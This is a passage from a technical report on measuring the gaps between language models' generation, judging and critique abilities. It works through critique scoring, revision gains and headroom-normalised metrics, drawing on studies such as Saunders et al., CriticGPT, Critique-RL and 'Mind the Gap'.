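The correlation also can't show which skill is stronger, since swapping the two sets of scores leaves it unchanged. In one respect, a high correlation even counts against a GD gap. If a judge ranks every answer to a question exactly as the generator's probabilities do, the answer it scores highest is the one the generator gave the highest probability. Choosing that answer may still beat a random sample, as it did for Codex-S, but it doesn't require a judge. A judge improves on that choice only where its ranking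 differs from the generator's and is correct.

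## Scoring critique: what counts as catching a flaw

Critiques have no answer key, so people have to judge whether each one is valid, and they do this inconsistently. In one sample from Saunders and colleagues, a model had to say what is strange about a story, and it answered that the story is about a world with an eighth day. Labelers accepted the critique "The answer could mention the Transitioners" but rejected "The answer should mention the Transitioners", although both point out the same omission. Overall, labelers agreed on about 75% of comparisons between critiques, no more often than they agreed on comparisons between answers.

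### How much the oracle helps

In the 2022 definition of C, an oracle checks the critiques, so the model can guess at flaws without a penalty. But if the discriminator wrongly judges a good answer to be flawed, that answer drops in the ranking.

The earlier formulas show how much this matters. With two answers per question and a perfect oracle, the GC gap is *p*(1 − *p*)*h*, where *h* is the share of wrong answers that receive a valid critique, and the CD gap is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1 − *h*). Now remove the oracle and make the model judge its own critiques. If it accepts a false critique on a share *f* of right answers, the gaps become

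GC gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(*h* − *f*)

CD gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1 − *h* + *f*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, the GD gap is 0.15, and the other two depend on the checker:

| Who checks the critiques | *h* | *f* | GC gap | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | +0.025 |
| Oracle | 0.7 | 0 | 0.175 | −0.025 |
| The model itself | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.100 | +0.050 |

The last two rows describe the same critiques. Critique is ahead of discrimination when an oracle checks them and behind when the model does.

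The last row assumes that, for wrong answers, the model accepts all its valid critiques and rejects all its invalid ones. If it also accepts 30% of the invalid ones, it flags 79% of the wrong answers, and the CD gap shrinks to about 0.03. An invalid critique of a wrong answer still helps select the right answer, so critiques that would mislead a reader can raise the score on a selection test without an oracle.

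The oracle helps much more when the model gets more attempts. Suppose a single critique is valid for 20% of wrong answers. If the model writes eight critiques and their chances of being valid are independent, at least one is valid with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The GC gap rises from 0.05 to 0.21 and the CD gap falls from +0.10 to −0.06, although the model itself has not changed. In practice, the critiques are far from independent. For example, four of the six critiques sampled for the eighth-day answer mention the Transitioners. In the extreme case, where the model always catches the same 20% of wrong answers and never the others, eight attempts are no better than one.

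Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this "search effect" but argue that it should be quite small for very large models. Their reasoning is that checking a critique is easier than finding one, so these models should learn to predict what the human will accept. They add that any remaining advantage is a real benefit of having a human in the loop.

The second point is right if the aim is to predict how well people will do with a critic's help, because those people will also check the critiques. It is less convincing if the aim is to find out what the model can articulate, since a lucky guess that a human confirms isn't something the model knew. The argument about scale depends on critiques being easy to check. That is clearly true for a 3-SAT clause, but the 75% agreement rate makes it doubtful for summaries.

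An advantage for critique could have other causes. Saunders and colleagues suggest that writing a critique may help a model judge the answer, in the same way that reasoning step by step helps it solve problems. Critiquing also uses more computation than giving a yes/no verdict. To attribute a negative CD gap to the oracle, a tester has to rerun the measurement without it.

### Taking the human out of C

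Saunders and colleagues tried this on summaries, using the model's helpfulness score, which is the probability it assigns to a critique being valid and helpful. They compared five versions of C:

| Version | Critiques per answer | Who selects the critique | Who judges the answer by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | No selection | Human |
| C₈ | 8 | Model, by helpfulness score | Human |
| Cₕ₈ | 8 | Human, taking the most severe valid one | Human |
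| Cₘ | 1 | No selection | Model, by helpfulness score |
| Cₘ₈ | 8 | Model, by helpfulness score | Model, by the same score |

With a human as the final judge, C₈ did better than C, and Cₕ₈ did better still. The gain from C to C₈ is useful in practice because the human still reads only one critique per answer. Cₕ₈ takes about eight times as much reading and gives the model eight attempts with an oracle, but it still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. The positive CD gap on summaries therefore isn't just a result of sampling one unlucky critique.

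The versions without a human are harder to interpret. Cₘ was about as good as C, although by the arithmetic above, it should have been worse because the model checks its own critiques. This may be because the helpfulness score is graded, so it can separate two answers that a human would call tied. The score may also pick up signs that an answer is poor, whatever the critique is about, in which case Cₘ is partly a second discriminator.

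It is unclear whether eight critiques helped the model judge answers. Saunders and colleagues describe an apparent improvement for large models in one place and no clear benefit in another. Both are plausible because, without an oracle, extra attempts also produce more false alarms. Suppose each critique has a 20% chance of persuading the model that a wrong answer is flawed, and a 10% chance of doing so for a right answer. The difference between the two flagging rates is 10 points with one critique and 27 points with six independent critiques (74% against 47%), but only 3 points with 32, because nearly every answer gets flagged.

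The helpfulness score also doesn't measure severity. The model might assign a 95% probability that a complaint about repetition is valid and an 80% probability that the complaint about the missing video game is valid. Cₘ would then keep the summary that leaves out the game, even if that is the more serious flaw. Saunders and colleagues couldn't fix this because they had no model trained to predict severity.

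### Honest and misleading summaries

All of these comparisons rely on labelers to say which summary is better, and labelers miss flaws, so Saunders and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They paired summaries written honestly with summaries written to mislead, and measured how often their largest model picked the honest one. The model chose by either the discriminator's score or the helpfulness score of its best critique out of *N*.

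The critique-based choice improved as *N* grew but never matched the discriminator, and it appeared to level off below it. This supports the positive CD gap on summaries. It also makes it less likely that the gap has the mundane explanation that the discriminator learned whose writing tends to contain flaws, because the same labeler wrote both summaries in the assistance experiment, which used such pairs. The discriminator could still have picked up on the style of deliberately misleading writing.

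The levelling off may come from how helpfulness is scored rather than from critiques missing the flaws. Honest summaries have small flaws too, so with enough searching one can find a valid complaint about almost any of them. Saunders and colleagues note that their helpfulness model may favor nitpicks over severe flaws, and they expect a severity model to do better.

The researchers treat the experiment as a test of a simple form of debate, in which one model answers, another critiques, and a human accepts the answer only if the critique isn't helpful. The result suggests that, for this task, this form of debate would provide a worse training signal than direct human labels. But the labels here were already fairly good. Debate would be more valuable where labelers err systematically, which is hard to test with summaries that people can check in ten minutes.

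### The rate of helpful critiques

The simplest way to score critiques is to measure the percentage that are helpful, but this rate needs a clear denominator. Suppose a weak model's answers are flawed 85% of the time and 40% of its critiques of those flawed answers are helpful. Then helpful critiques of flawed answers make up 34% of all its critiques. If a stronger model's answers are flawed 70% of the time and 48% of its critiques of those answers are helpful, its overall rate is also about 34%. The overall rate doesn't show the 8-point improvement in critiques of flawed answers.

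Saunders and colleagues report the rate both ways. Larger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often, even when the rate included all answers and although larger models' answers were harder to critique. The best model's critiques were helpful more often than those of general instruction-following models, but much less often than humans' critiques. To check for nitpicking, the labelers also marked whether each critique was clearly and unambiguously helpful.

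On the artificial tasks, the rate over wrong answers equals *h*, so it converts directly into a GC gap if the tester has the rate for each question. For summaries, the rate doesn't convert because it ignores severity. Restricting the rate to answers in which people found a flaw also leaves out flaws that only the model would have noticed.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

A critic that makes ten complaints is more likely to find the real problem than one that makes two, but it is also more likely to report a problem that doesn't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* measured both. It describes CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 and trained to review Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. Other critiques could then be scored on whether they caught that bug.

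The contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how helpful it was overall. Having a description of a known bug helped them agree. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than naturally occurring ones, partly because contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts.

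CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it invented problems and nitpicked much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems. These results come from a 2024 model reviewing short pieces of code, so the method is more useful today than the exact figures.

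That method can also measure the trade-off between thoroughness and false claims. For each piece of code, the system sampled 28 critiques and chose one by adding a bonus for length to a predicted quality score. Changing the bonus produced a curve, with more thorough critiques at one end and fewer false claims at the other. Comparing two critics' curves shows whether one finds more real problems at the same rate of false claims, while a comparison at a single point can mislead because one critic may just report more problems, real or not. The paper doesn't identify which point on the curve is best for training.

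A critic can also search for flaws that nobody has labeled. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

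*Counsel* (2026) scores individual complaints in more detail. People reviewed the errors that model judges had flagged in AI agents' work and marked each as "spot on", as correctly located but poorly reasoned, or as wrongly flagged. The middle category matters for a CD gap because it separates noticing a problem from explaining it. More reasoning effort improved the judges' critiques. The study mainly measures precision, the share of complaints that are right. But because every judge reviews the same work, their numbers of correct complaints also rank them by recall, the share of real errors found, even when the total number of errors is unknown.

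*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calculates precision and recall by matching a model's complaints to human ones. If a model makes five points, people made four, and three match, precision is 60%, recall is 75%, and their harmonic mean, F1, is 67%. This avoids having someone judge every critique from scratch, but it counts any flaw the people missed as a false claim. If the model's other two points were valid, its actual precision was 100%. Since labelers in the 2022 experiment missed a large share of flaws, the method could seriously penalize a critic that finds more than they do.

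Inserted errors avoid that problem but are less natural. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* tests a judge of reasoning this way, by inserting known errors into valid records. A tester who does this should also include untouched examples, or a critic that always objects will look better than it is.

An accurate critique may still fail to help its reader. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether a model's justification of an answer helps raters tell if the answer is correct. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger models and further training improved accuracy, but this measure stayed flat or got worse, especially on wrong answers. Most raters were language models, checked against a small human study. The paper studies justifications, but the same test would suit critiques. It would penalize persuasive attacks on correct answers, which a search for known bugs doesn't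 measure.

### Locating the first wrong step

In maths, a critique can be checked against something like an answer key. *ProcessBench* (2024) gives a model a worked solution and requires it to name the first wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A critic that gets 90% of the sound solutions and 30% of the flawed ones right scores 45%, although its plain average is 60%, and one that approves everything scores zero. For a ten-step solution, a random guess among the steps and "no error" is right 9% of the time.

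This makes the test stricter than a yes/no verdict, but a model can still score well without explaining the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses ProcessBench to evaluate a discriminator that only gives each step a probability of being valid. The prediction is the first step whose probability falls below 0.5.

Even a written critique can name the right step for the wrong reason. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly located the error in the second step of a solution to a handshake problem, but then changed the answer to 22 when the right answer was 12. The paper therefore counts a critique as successful only if it names the right step and its correction leads to a valid solution.

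Locations are harder to match in longer work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares a model's objections to mathematics papers with errors that the papers' authors later corrected. If the known error is in Theorem 1, an objection to Proposition 1.1 inside that theorem counts as a match. The paper acknowledges that the real error might have been in Proposition 1.2. Its stricter alternative accepts only objections to the theorem itself, which could reject a critique for locating the error more precisely than the answer key does. Anyone reporting a location score should state the matching rule and check some of the matches by hand.

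### Improvement after revision

If a critique is useful, someone should be able to use it to improve the answer. Scoring the revised answer puts critique in the same unit as generation and requires no judgement of the critique itself. For right-or-wrong answers,

gain = (1 − *p*)*e* − *pb*

where *e* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *b* is the share of right answers it breaks. With *e* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the gain is 10 points at *p* = 0.5 but −2 points at *p* = 0.8. A critic can therefore appear to get worse just because the first answers improved.

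The main objection is that revision also tests editing skill. In the Minecraft example, the only change requested in the critique is to mention a video game, but the revised summary includes the name Minecraft, which the editor had to find in the passage. Revision can fail despite a good critique if the editor is poor, and a good editor can fix an answer without any critique, perhaps by starting again.

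Saunders and colleagues included baselines to separate these effects. They compared revisions that used a critique with direct refinements, where the model improves an answer without seeing a critique. They also compared these revisions with best-of-8, where the model writes eight new answers and the discriminator picks one. Revision helped large models but did little or nothing for small ones. Revisions that used critiques appeared to beat direct refinement, but only when the model first picked the critique with the highest helpfulness score from several.

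That advantage may disappear when the methods use equal computation. Choosing among several critiques and then revising was about as good as best-of-8, which uses roughly the same amount. Sampling eight direct refinements and choosing the best seemed to be better still. Critiques do contain useful information, but the experiment doesn't show that writing them is the best use of the computation.

The discriminator also affected the results. Saunders and colleagues used it to compare each revision with the original, so the model could keep its first answer. Without that option, small models did exceptionally badly when revising from critiques. A replication should report results with and without this safeguard, since a good discriminator can hide the damage that bad critiques do.

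Using several editors makes a critique's score depend less on any one of them. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) gives a critic's feedback to five different models and scores their revised answers. It separately tests the same critic as a pairwise judge.

*RealCritic* instead has the critic write a correction and scores whether the corrected answer is right. A critic could ignore the given answer and solve the problem again, which the benchmark tries to prevent through its prompt and a later check. A model that did this would score about the same as its ordinary accuracy, so that accuracy is the baseline to beat. If scores were compared only with the accuracy of the original answers, a strong solver would get credit for critique skill whenever it reviewed a weaker model's work.

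*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* raises the same problem with human participants, who either answered a question or read two other people's answers, critiqued them and gave a final answer. On Chinese civil service exam questions, accuracy was 69.7% for answering and 84.4% for critiquing. However, a majority vote among five independent answers scored 83.6%, compared with 84.9% for critiques combined at the same total effort. That 1.3-point difference is less than one question on a 64-question test. The difference was larger on high school maths, where majority voting scored 81.8% and combined critiques scored 86.6%, so critiquing may add something there beyond the benefit of having more answers to compare.

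### Separate scores for judging and critiquing

Many benchmarks don't separate discrimination from critique. In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), which tests models on images and text, "critique accuracy" is the share of correct yes/no verdicts, which this report calls discrimination. A separate score rates the written critique against a reference critique whose score is fixed at 8 points.

The distinction makes a big difference. *RealCritic* had people rate critiques from CriticBench, which treats a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer is right:

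| Human rating of the critique | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low quality | 26.0% | 4.1% |

The verdict was right in 81.3% of critiques, but about a third of the critiques with the right verdict were low-quality. The paper says about 30% of low-quality critiques pass as good ones, but the figures in its table imply 86% (26.0 out of 30.1). Only 79% of high-quality critiques had the right verdict, so in this sample a right verdict was not a sign of a better critique.

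Explanations can be checked exactly on a formal task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asks models to judge whether an equational proof is correct, and the best model, Gemini 3.1, reached 98%. A harder level also requires a detailed account of correct proofs, and the hardest extends this to incorrect ones, where performance dropped further. Some drop is expected, because a full account also requires the right verdict and is much harder to guess. The raw difference is therefore not a CD gap, but it shows that near-perfect verdicts don't guarantee equally good explanations.

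Whether a model writes its verdict before or after its critique may also matter. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that gave the verdict first, the critique first, or a verdict with no critique. Giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. In seven of eight, it also produced better agreement between critique and verdict than giving the verdict last. These results don't support the idea that writing a critique first helps a model judge. Agreement is a weak sign of a good critique, though, because a model can write a consistent justification for a wrong verdict.

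The clearest evidence that the skills can develop separately comes from training. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to judge an answer and give feedback on it. A fixed model, the actor, then used the feedback to revise the answer. They measured the accuracy of the critics' verdicts separately from the gain from revision. When they rewarded critics only for the actor's results, the critics got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at the other. Some became too cautious and left errors in place, while others objected too often and led the actor to change right answers to wrong ones.

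Their own method first rewards the critic for correct verdicts, then for successful revisions as well. The table shows results on the MATH benchmark, with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model for both actor and critic. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward the critic for revised answers. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced CTRL.

| Critic training | Verdict accuracy | Points above always answering "wrong" | Gain from revision |
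|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.5% | 3.4 | 7.3 points |
| Retroformer | 65.1% | 2.0 | 7.6 points |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 6.2 | 9.2 points |
| Critique-RL | 82.8% | 19.7 | 11.7 points |

The actor was right 36.9% of the time, so a critic that rejected every answer would have a verdict accuracy of 63.1%. Three of the four critics barely beat that, yet the actor's accuracy rose by 7 to 9 points after their feedback. Part of the gain may come from the second attempt alone, because the paper compares the revised answers with the actor's first answers, not with answers revised without a critique. The paper also reports the best results from each training run, which probably makes all the trained critics look slightly better than they are.

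Critics that judge answers about equally well can also differ in how much they help revision. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, two critics based on Qwen2.5-7B had similar verdict accuracy, with 72.2% for one trained on its own successful critiques and 71.7% for CTRL. But revision with the first critic lowered answer accuracy by 5.5 points, while revision with CTRL raised it by 1.6.

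Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with an oracle that supplied the right verdict, so the critics only had to give feedback. Every method improved, as expected, since the critic no longer had to decide which answers needed changing. Critique-RL still performed best, so its advantage didn't come only from better verdicts. An oracle condition would be useful in any revision test, because comparing results with and without it shows how much wrong verdicts lower the results.

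In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) used one model as both critic and editor. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to check solutions step by step, and kept a critique of a wrong solution as training data only if the revision based on it reached the right answer. This rule can discard a good critique when the editor fails to fix the solution, and keep a bad one when the editor fixes it anyway.

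They then used the trained model either to revise its solutions repeatedly or to filter out flawed ones before a majority vote:

| Test | Revision | Filtering 96 solutions before a vote |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.7% → 93.3% | 94.8% → 95.4% |
| MATH500 | 57.6% → 57.8% | 64.6% → 66.6% |
| AGIEval, after training on MATH | 59.8% → 63.7% | 61.0% → 61.2% |

On MATH500, filtering gained ten questions out of 500 and revision gained one. On AGIEval, a collection of standardized exams, filtering gained 0.2 points and revision gained 3.9. Filtering and revision have different starting points, since a majority vote has already removed many errors before filtering can help. Still, someone who tested this model only on MATH500 would conclude that it judges solutions better than it repairs them, the opposite of what they would conclude from AGIEval alone.

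## Comparing gaps between models of different strength

Suppose selection adds 15 points to a weak model's accuracy and 5 points to a strong model's. The strong model could have the smaller gap without being the worse judge, because it makes fewer mistakes for a judge to correct and those mistakes tend to be subtler. To find out whether judging skill keeps up with generation as models improve, a tester has to separate it from these two effects.

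### Three scales

The absolute gap is D − G, as in the earlier sections. There are two common ways to adjust it for the room that a judge has to work with:

relative gap = (D − G) / (1 − G)

share of headroom = (D − G) / (oracle − G)

The relative gap is the gap divided by the distance to a perfect score, while the share of headroom is the gap divided by what an oracle would gain from choosing among the same samples.

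In best-of-2, where the absolute gap is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1), an oracle gains *p*(1 − *p*). The relative gap is therefore *p*(2*a* − 1) and the share of headroom is 2*a* − 1. For a judge with a pairwise accuracy of 0.8, this gives:

| Generator accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
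| 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

On 1,000 questions, a generator with *p* = 0.5 makes 500 mistakes and selection removes a net 150 of them, while a generator with *p* = 0.9 makes 100 mistakes and selection removes a net 54. The absolute gap is useful for estimating how many more right answers selection will give. The relative gap is the fraction of mistakes that selection removes, which matters more when each remaining mistake has serious consequences. The share of headroom is the best of the three for comparing judges, and here it stays at 0.60 because the judge is equally good in every row.

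The relative gap rises even though the judge doesn't improve. When a strong generator gets one answer wrong, its other answer is probably right, so the judge more often has a correct answer to choose instead. The relative gap can even rise while the judge gets worse. If subtler mistakes lower the pairwise accuracy to 0.7 at *p* = 0.9, the relative gap is 0.36, up from 0.30 at *p* = 0.5, but the share of headroom falls from 0.60 to 0.40.

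With more than two samples, the share of headroom also depends on the generator. The lenient judge from the earlier comparison, which accepts every right answer and 40% of wrong ones, gets 43% of the headroom at *n* = 8 when *p* = 0.5, but 57% when *p* = 0.9. As *n* grows, an oracle almost always finds a right answer, so the share of headroom approaches the relative gap.

Graded quality can behave differently. If quality and the judge's scores are jointly normal, the share of headroom equals the correlation between them at any *n*. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) checks this in a simulation, where a judge with a correlation of 0.5 got 50.2% of a perfect judge's gain when choosing among 4,096 answers. This confirms the mathematics, but real judges can make errors that normal noise doesn't capture, as Gao and colleagues found.

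### Real results on the three scales

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, sampled five programs for each LiveCodeBench coding problem from a Qwen3.6 model and tried several ways of choosing one. Some used a language model, and others ran the programs on tests. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) has a similar comparison for a different task, in which one model wrote critical-thinking questions and another selected up to three useful ones. Converting both sets of results gives:

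| Selection method | Without selection | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: tests supplied with the problem | 72.3% | 8.1 points | 29% | 69% |
| Code: same-family language model | 72.3% | 3.5 points | 13% | 30% |
| Code: tests written by a model | 72.3% | 2.7 points | 10% | 23% |
| Critical-thinking questions: language model | 55.9% | 3.4 points | 8% | 10% |

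The judge of critical-thinking questions did better than the model-written tests on the absolute scale but worse on the other two, because an oracle could have gained 34.2 points on the critical-thinking questions and only 11.7 on the coding problems. The judge's 3.4-point gain was statistically significant, but it was only about a tenth of the gain an oracle could have made.

The share is unreliable when the headroom is small. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, Hu found that all five answers were the same for 87.5% of questions, and an oracle could gain only 3.03 points, or six questions. A single question therefore changes the share by 17 points. Language-model selectors lost accuracy on this test. A weaker model had even less headroom on it, so a weak generator doesn't always give a judge more room to improve accuracy.

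### Judge benchmarks that use headroom

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests ten judges on answers from up to eight generators. The judges have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each question in the reranking test, a judge chooses among ten answers, and its score is

(judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

where "greedy" is the accuracy of greedy decoding, meaning sampling at temperature 0. The benchmark uses this formula because accuracy without a judge differs so much between datasets and generators.

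The choice of zero matters a lot. With zero set at greedy decoding, picking at random scores −0.193, because greedy answers were better than average. The judge Prometheus-2 7B scored −0.107, which is better than random choice but worse than not using a judge, so its GD gap is positive. Moving the zero to random choice would raise its score to roughly 0.07 and that of the best judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, from 0.177 to about 0.31. Greedy decoding is the right baseline for deciding whether a judge is worth running, and random choice for measuring whether it can discriminate.

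The 8B version of Skywork-Critic scored only 0.039, even though it was 4 points less accurate than the 70B version on the older benchmark RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because the two answers in each pair come from different generators, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. In JETTS, all the answers to a question come from the same generator.

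JETTS can't use the same scale for revision after a critique, because the editor can write an answer that wasn't among the samples, so there is no oracle score to use as an upper limit. It instead compares the revised answers with greedy decoding and ordinary reranking, and no judge's critiques lead to revisions that beat both.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* calls the share of headroom "recovery" and measures it from random choice. GPT-5, scoring four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, recovered 21.0%. In a separate test on pairs, GPT-5 had a pairwise accuracy of 80.6% and a recovery of 61.2% when it compared the two responses directly, and 60.5% and 21.1% when it scored them separately. Both recoveries are almost exactly 2*a* − 1. The direct comparisons were more accurate when the responses differed more in quality, so recovery weighted by those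 differences should have been higher than 2*a* − 1. The calculation therefore probably counted every pair equally.

The same paper shows how easily the choice of candidates can inflate recovery. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other responses apart. A weak generator that sometimes produces obvious nonsense can have the same effect. Its judge can recover a large share of the headroom by avoiding the nonsense, while a judge of a strong generator has to find subtle errors. Even the share of headroom recovered therefore doesn't fully separate a judge's skill from how hard the mistakes are to detect.

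### Does the gap grow with training compute?

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how the gap changes with model strength. It examines self-improvement, where a model generates answers, filters them by its own judgement and then trains on those that remain. Its "generation–verification gap" is the average quality of the answers that pass the filter minus the average quality of all the answers. This is a GD gap with filtering in place of best-of-*n*.

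They also define a relative gap. Let *p*ₓ be the generator's accuracy on question *x* and *k*ₓ the accuracy of the answers kept after filtering. For right-or-wrong answers,

relative gap = average over questions of (*k*ₓ − *p*ₓ) / (1 − *p*ₓ)

Their argument for it is that a generator with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, and its few errors are probably subtle.

For each question, the model wrote 128 answers at temperature 0.7 and judged each one once. The main tests were GSM8K and MATH. Song and colleagues used base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or chat, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They chose these to avoid confusing the effects of pre-training with those of later training. They compared four ways of judging:

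- Multiple choice: the probability that the model labels the answer "Correct" rather than "Incorrect".
- Reasoned verdict: a short justification followed by "correct" or "incorrect".
- Reasoned score: a short justification followed by a score from 1 to 10.
- Tournament: pairs of answers compared in knock-out rounds.

With some methods, especially the reasoned score, the relative gap rose with the compute used in pre-training, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap is linear in the logarithm of compute. It isn't perfectly monotonic in their own table: with a score threshold of 8, it falls from 6.9% for Qwen-1.5 4B to 5.5% for the 7B model. But most of the families follow the pattern, including Qwen-2, shown here on GSM8K with the same threshold:

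| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Relative gap ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.64 points | 1.6% | 0.06 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.78 points | 10.0% | 0.20 |
| 7B | 76.4% | 1.97 points | 13.7% | 0.18 |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.08 points | 14.3% | 0.18 |

The last column divides the relative gap by the generator's accuracy, as a rough check on whether judging improved. In best-of-2, the relative gap of a judge of constant skill is proportional to the generator's accuracy, so this ratio stays constant. This is also roughly true of a filter that accepts most answers, and these judges were lenient, most often giving a score of 10. Better generation could therefore explain the whole rise in the relative gap from 1.5B upwards. The step from 0.5B to 1.5B looks more like a real improvement in judging, as does the trend in the Llama-2 family, where the ratio rises from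 0.03 at 7B to 0.25 at 70B.

The pattern was less reliable in instruction-tuned models. It didn't appear in Qwen-1.5-Chat on GSM8K or Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH, and in the Qwen-1.5-Chat family even accuracy didn't rise steadily with size. It did appear in Llama-2-Chat, but with only three models. Song and colleagues point out that instruction-tuned models have more confounders, and that some, such as Llama 3.1, were already trained with a form of self-improvement. Since most people use instruction-tuned models, the trend in base models from 2024 and earlier is weak evidence about the models they use now.

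Further training can also shrink the gap. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the rate was similar for all four sizes tested. Pass@*k* rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*, so the gap may have shrunk because the samples became less varied rather than because the models became worse at judging them.

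### Averaging ratios can flip the sign

On GSM8K with a score threshold of 9, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 7B by 0.70 points, but the model's relative gap was −0.35%. The two numbers can have opposite signs because the relative gap averages one ratio per question.

Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 30% to 40% on a hard question and lowers it from 95% to 90% on an easy one. The average absolute gap is +2.5 points. The relative gaps are +0.14 on the hard question and −1 on the easy one, where the error rate doubled, so they average −0.43.

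A single question's relative gap can't exceed +1, but it can fall far below −1. With 128 samples, the worst cases are questions where 127 answers are right. If the filter keeps the wrong answer and only one of the right ones, accuracy drops from 99.2% to 50%, and the relative gap for that question is −63. On a test with 1,320 questions, this one question lowers the average by 4.8 percentage points. When all 128 answers are right, the ratio is 0/0, so anyone replicating the measurement also needs a rule for those questions.

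Dividing the average gap by the average distance to a perfect score is safer. For Qwen-1.5 7B, this gives 0.70/46.83, or +1.5%. The result always has the same sign as the absolute gap, and no single question can dominate it.

The published tables of Song and colleagues appear to mix the two calculations. For multiple choice, each model's relative gaps equal its absolute gaps divided by a fixed number, which for 17 of the 21 models is the average distance to a perfect score. The other methods' results don't fit this pattern. For Qwen-1.5 7B, multiple choice with the threshold at the 0.7 quantile has a relative gap of 15.3% and the reasoned verdict has 14.1%, so the two look almost equally good. If both used the ratio of averages, the reasoned verdict would have only 8.7%.

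### Changing one model at a time

When a model judges its own answers, switching to a larger model changes both the generator and the judge. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by having models in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families judge each other's answers. The absolute gap grew with the size of the judge when the generator was fixed, and shrank with the size of the generator when the judge was fixed.

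The first result is good evidence that larger models judge better, because they all judged the same answers. The second could come from less room for improvement or from subtler mistakes. Less room is a poor explanation for the Llama-2 generators. Their average accuracy on GSM8K ranges from 12% to 48%, and over that range the gap would normally grow with accuracy if the judge's skill stayed constant. More likely, the larger models' mistakes were harder to spot, as Song and colleagues suggest.

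JETTS found something similar for maths using its headroom scale. Judges helped more when they were larger relative to the generator, and those about a tenth of its size made results worse than greedy decoding on average. In instruction following, judges of every relative size helped. In code, relative size made no difference, and judges made results worse on average. So a small judge can help a large generator on some tasks, but not reliably on those that need careful reasoning.

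### Sudoku

If checking is much easier than solving, one might expect even weak models to have a large gap. Song and colleagues tested this on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, each with a single solution. Checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, whereas solving general Sudoku is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the grid grows. Here are some of the results:

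| Model | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 points | −0.15% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62% | +0.04 points | −0.61% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 points | −0.01% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82% | +16.99 points | +20.81% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63% | −0.84 points | −36.12% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68% | +5.50 points | +6.87% |

Only some of the largest models gained much from filtering. Qwen-2 72B nearly tripled its accuracy, but its relative gap is only 21% because most of the answers it kept were still wrong. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B solved almost the same share of puzzles, yet filtering hurt one and helped the other, so neither size nor generation accuracy predicts the gap here.

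Song and colleagues suggest that models see many examples of checking maths in pre-training but few of checking Sudoku, and that smaller models can't reason well enough to check Sudoku without them. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The complexity argument is also weaker than it seems for such small puzzles, because it concerns how difficulty grows with grid size.

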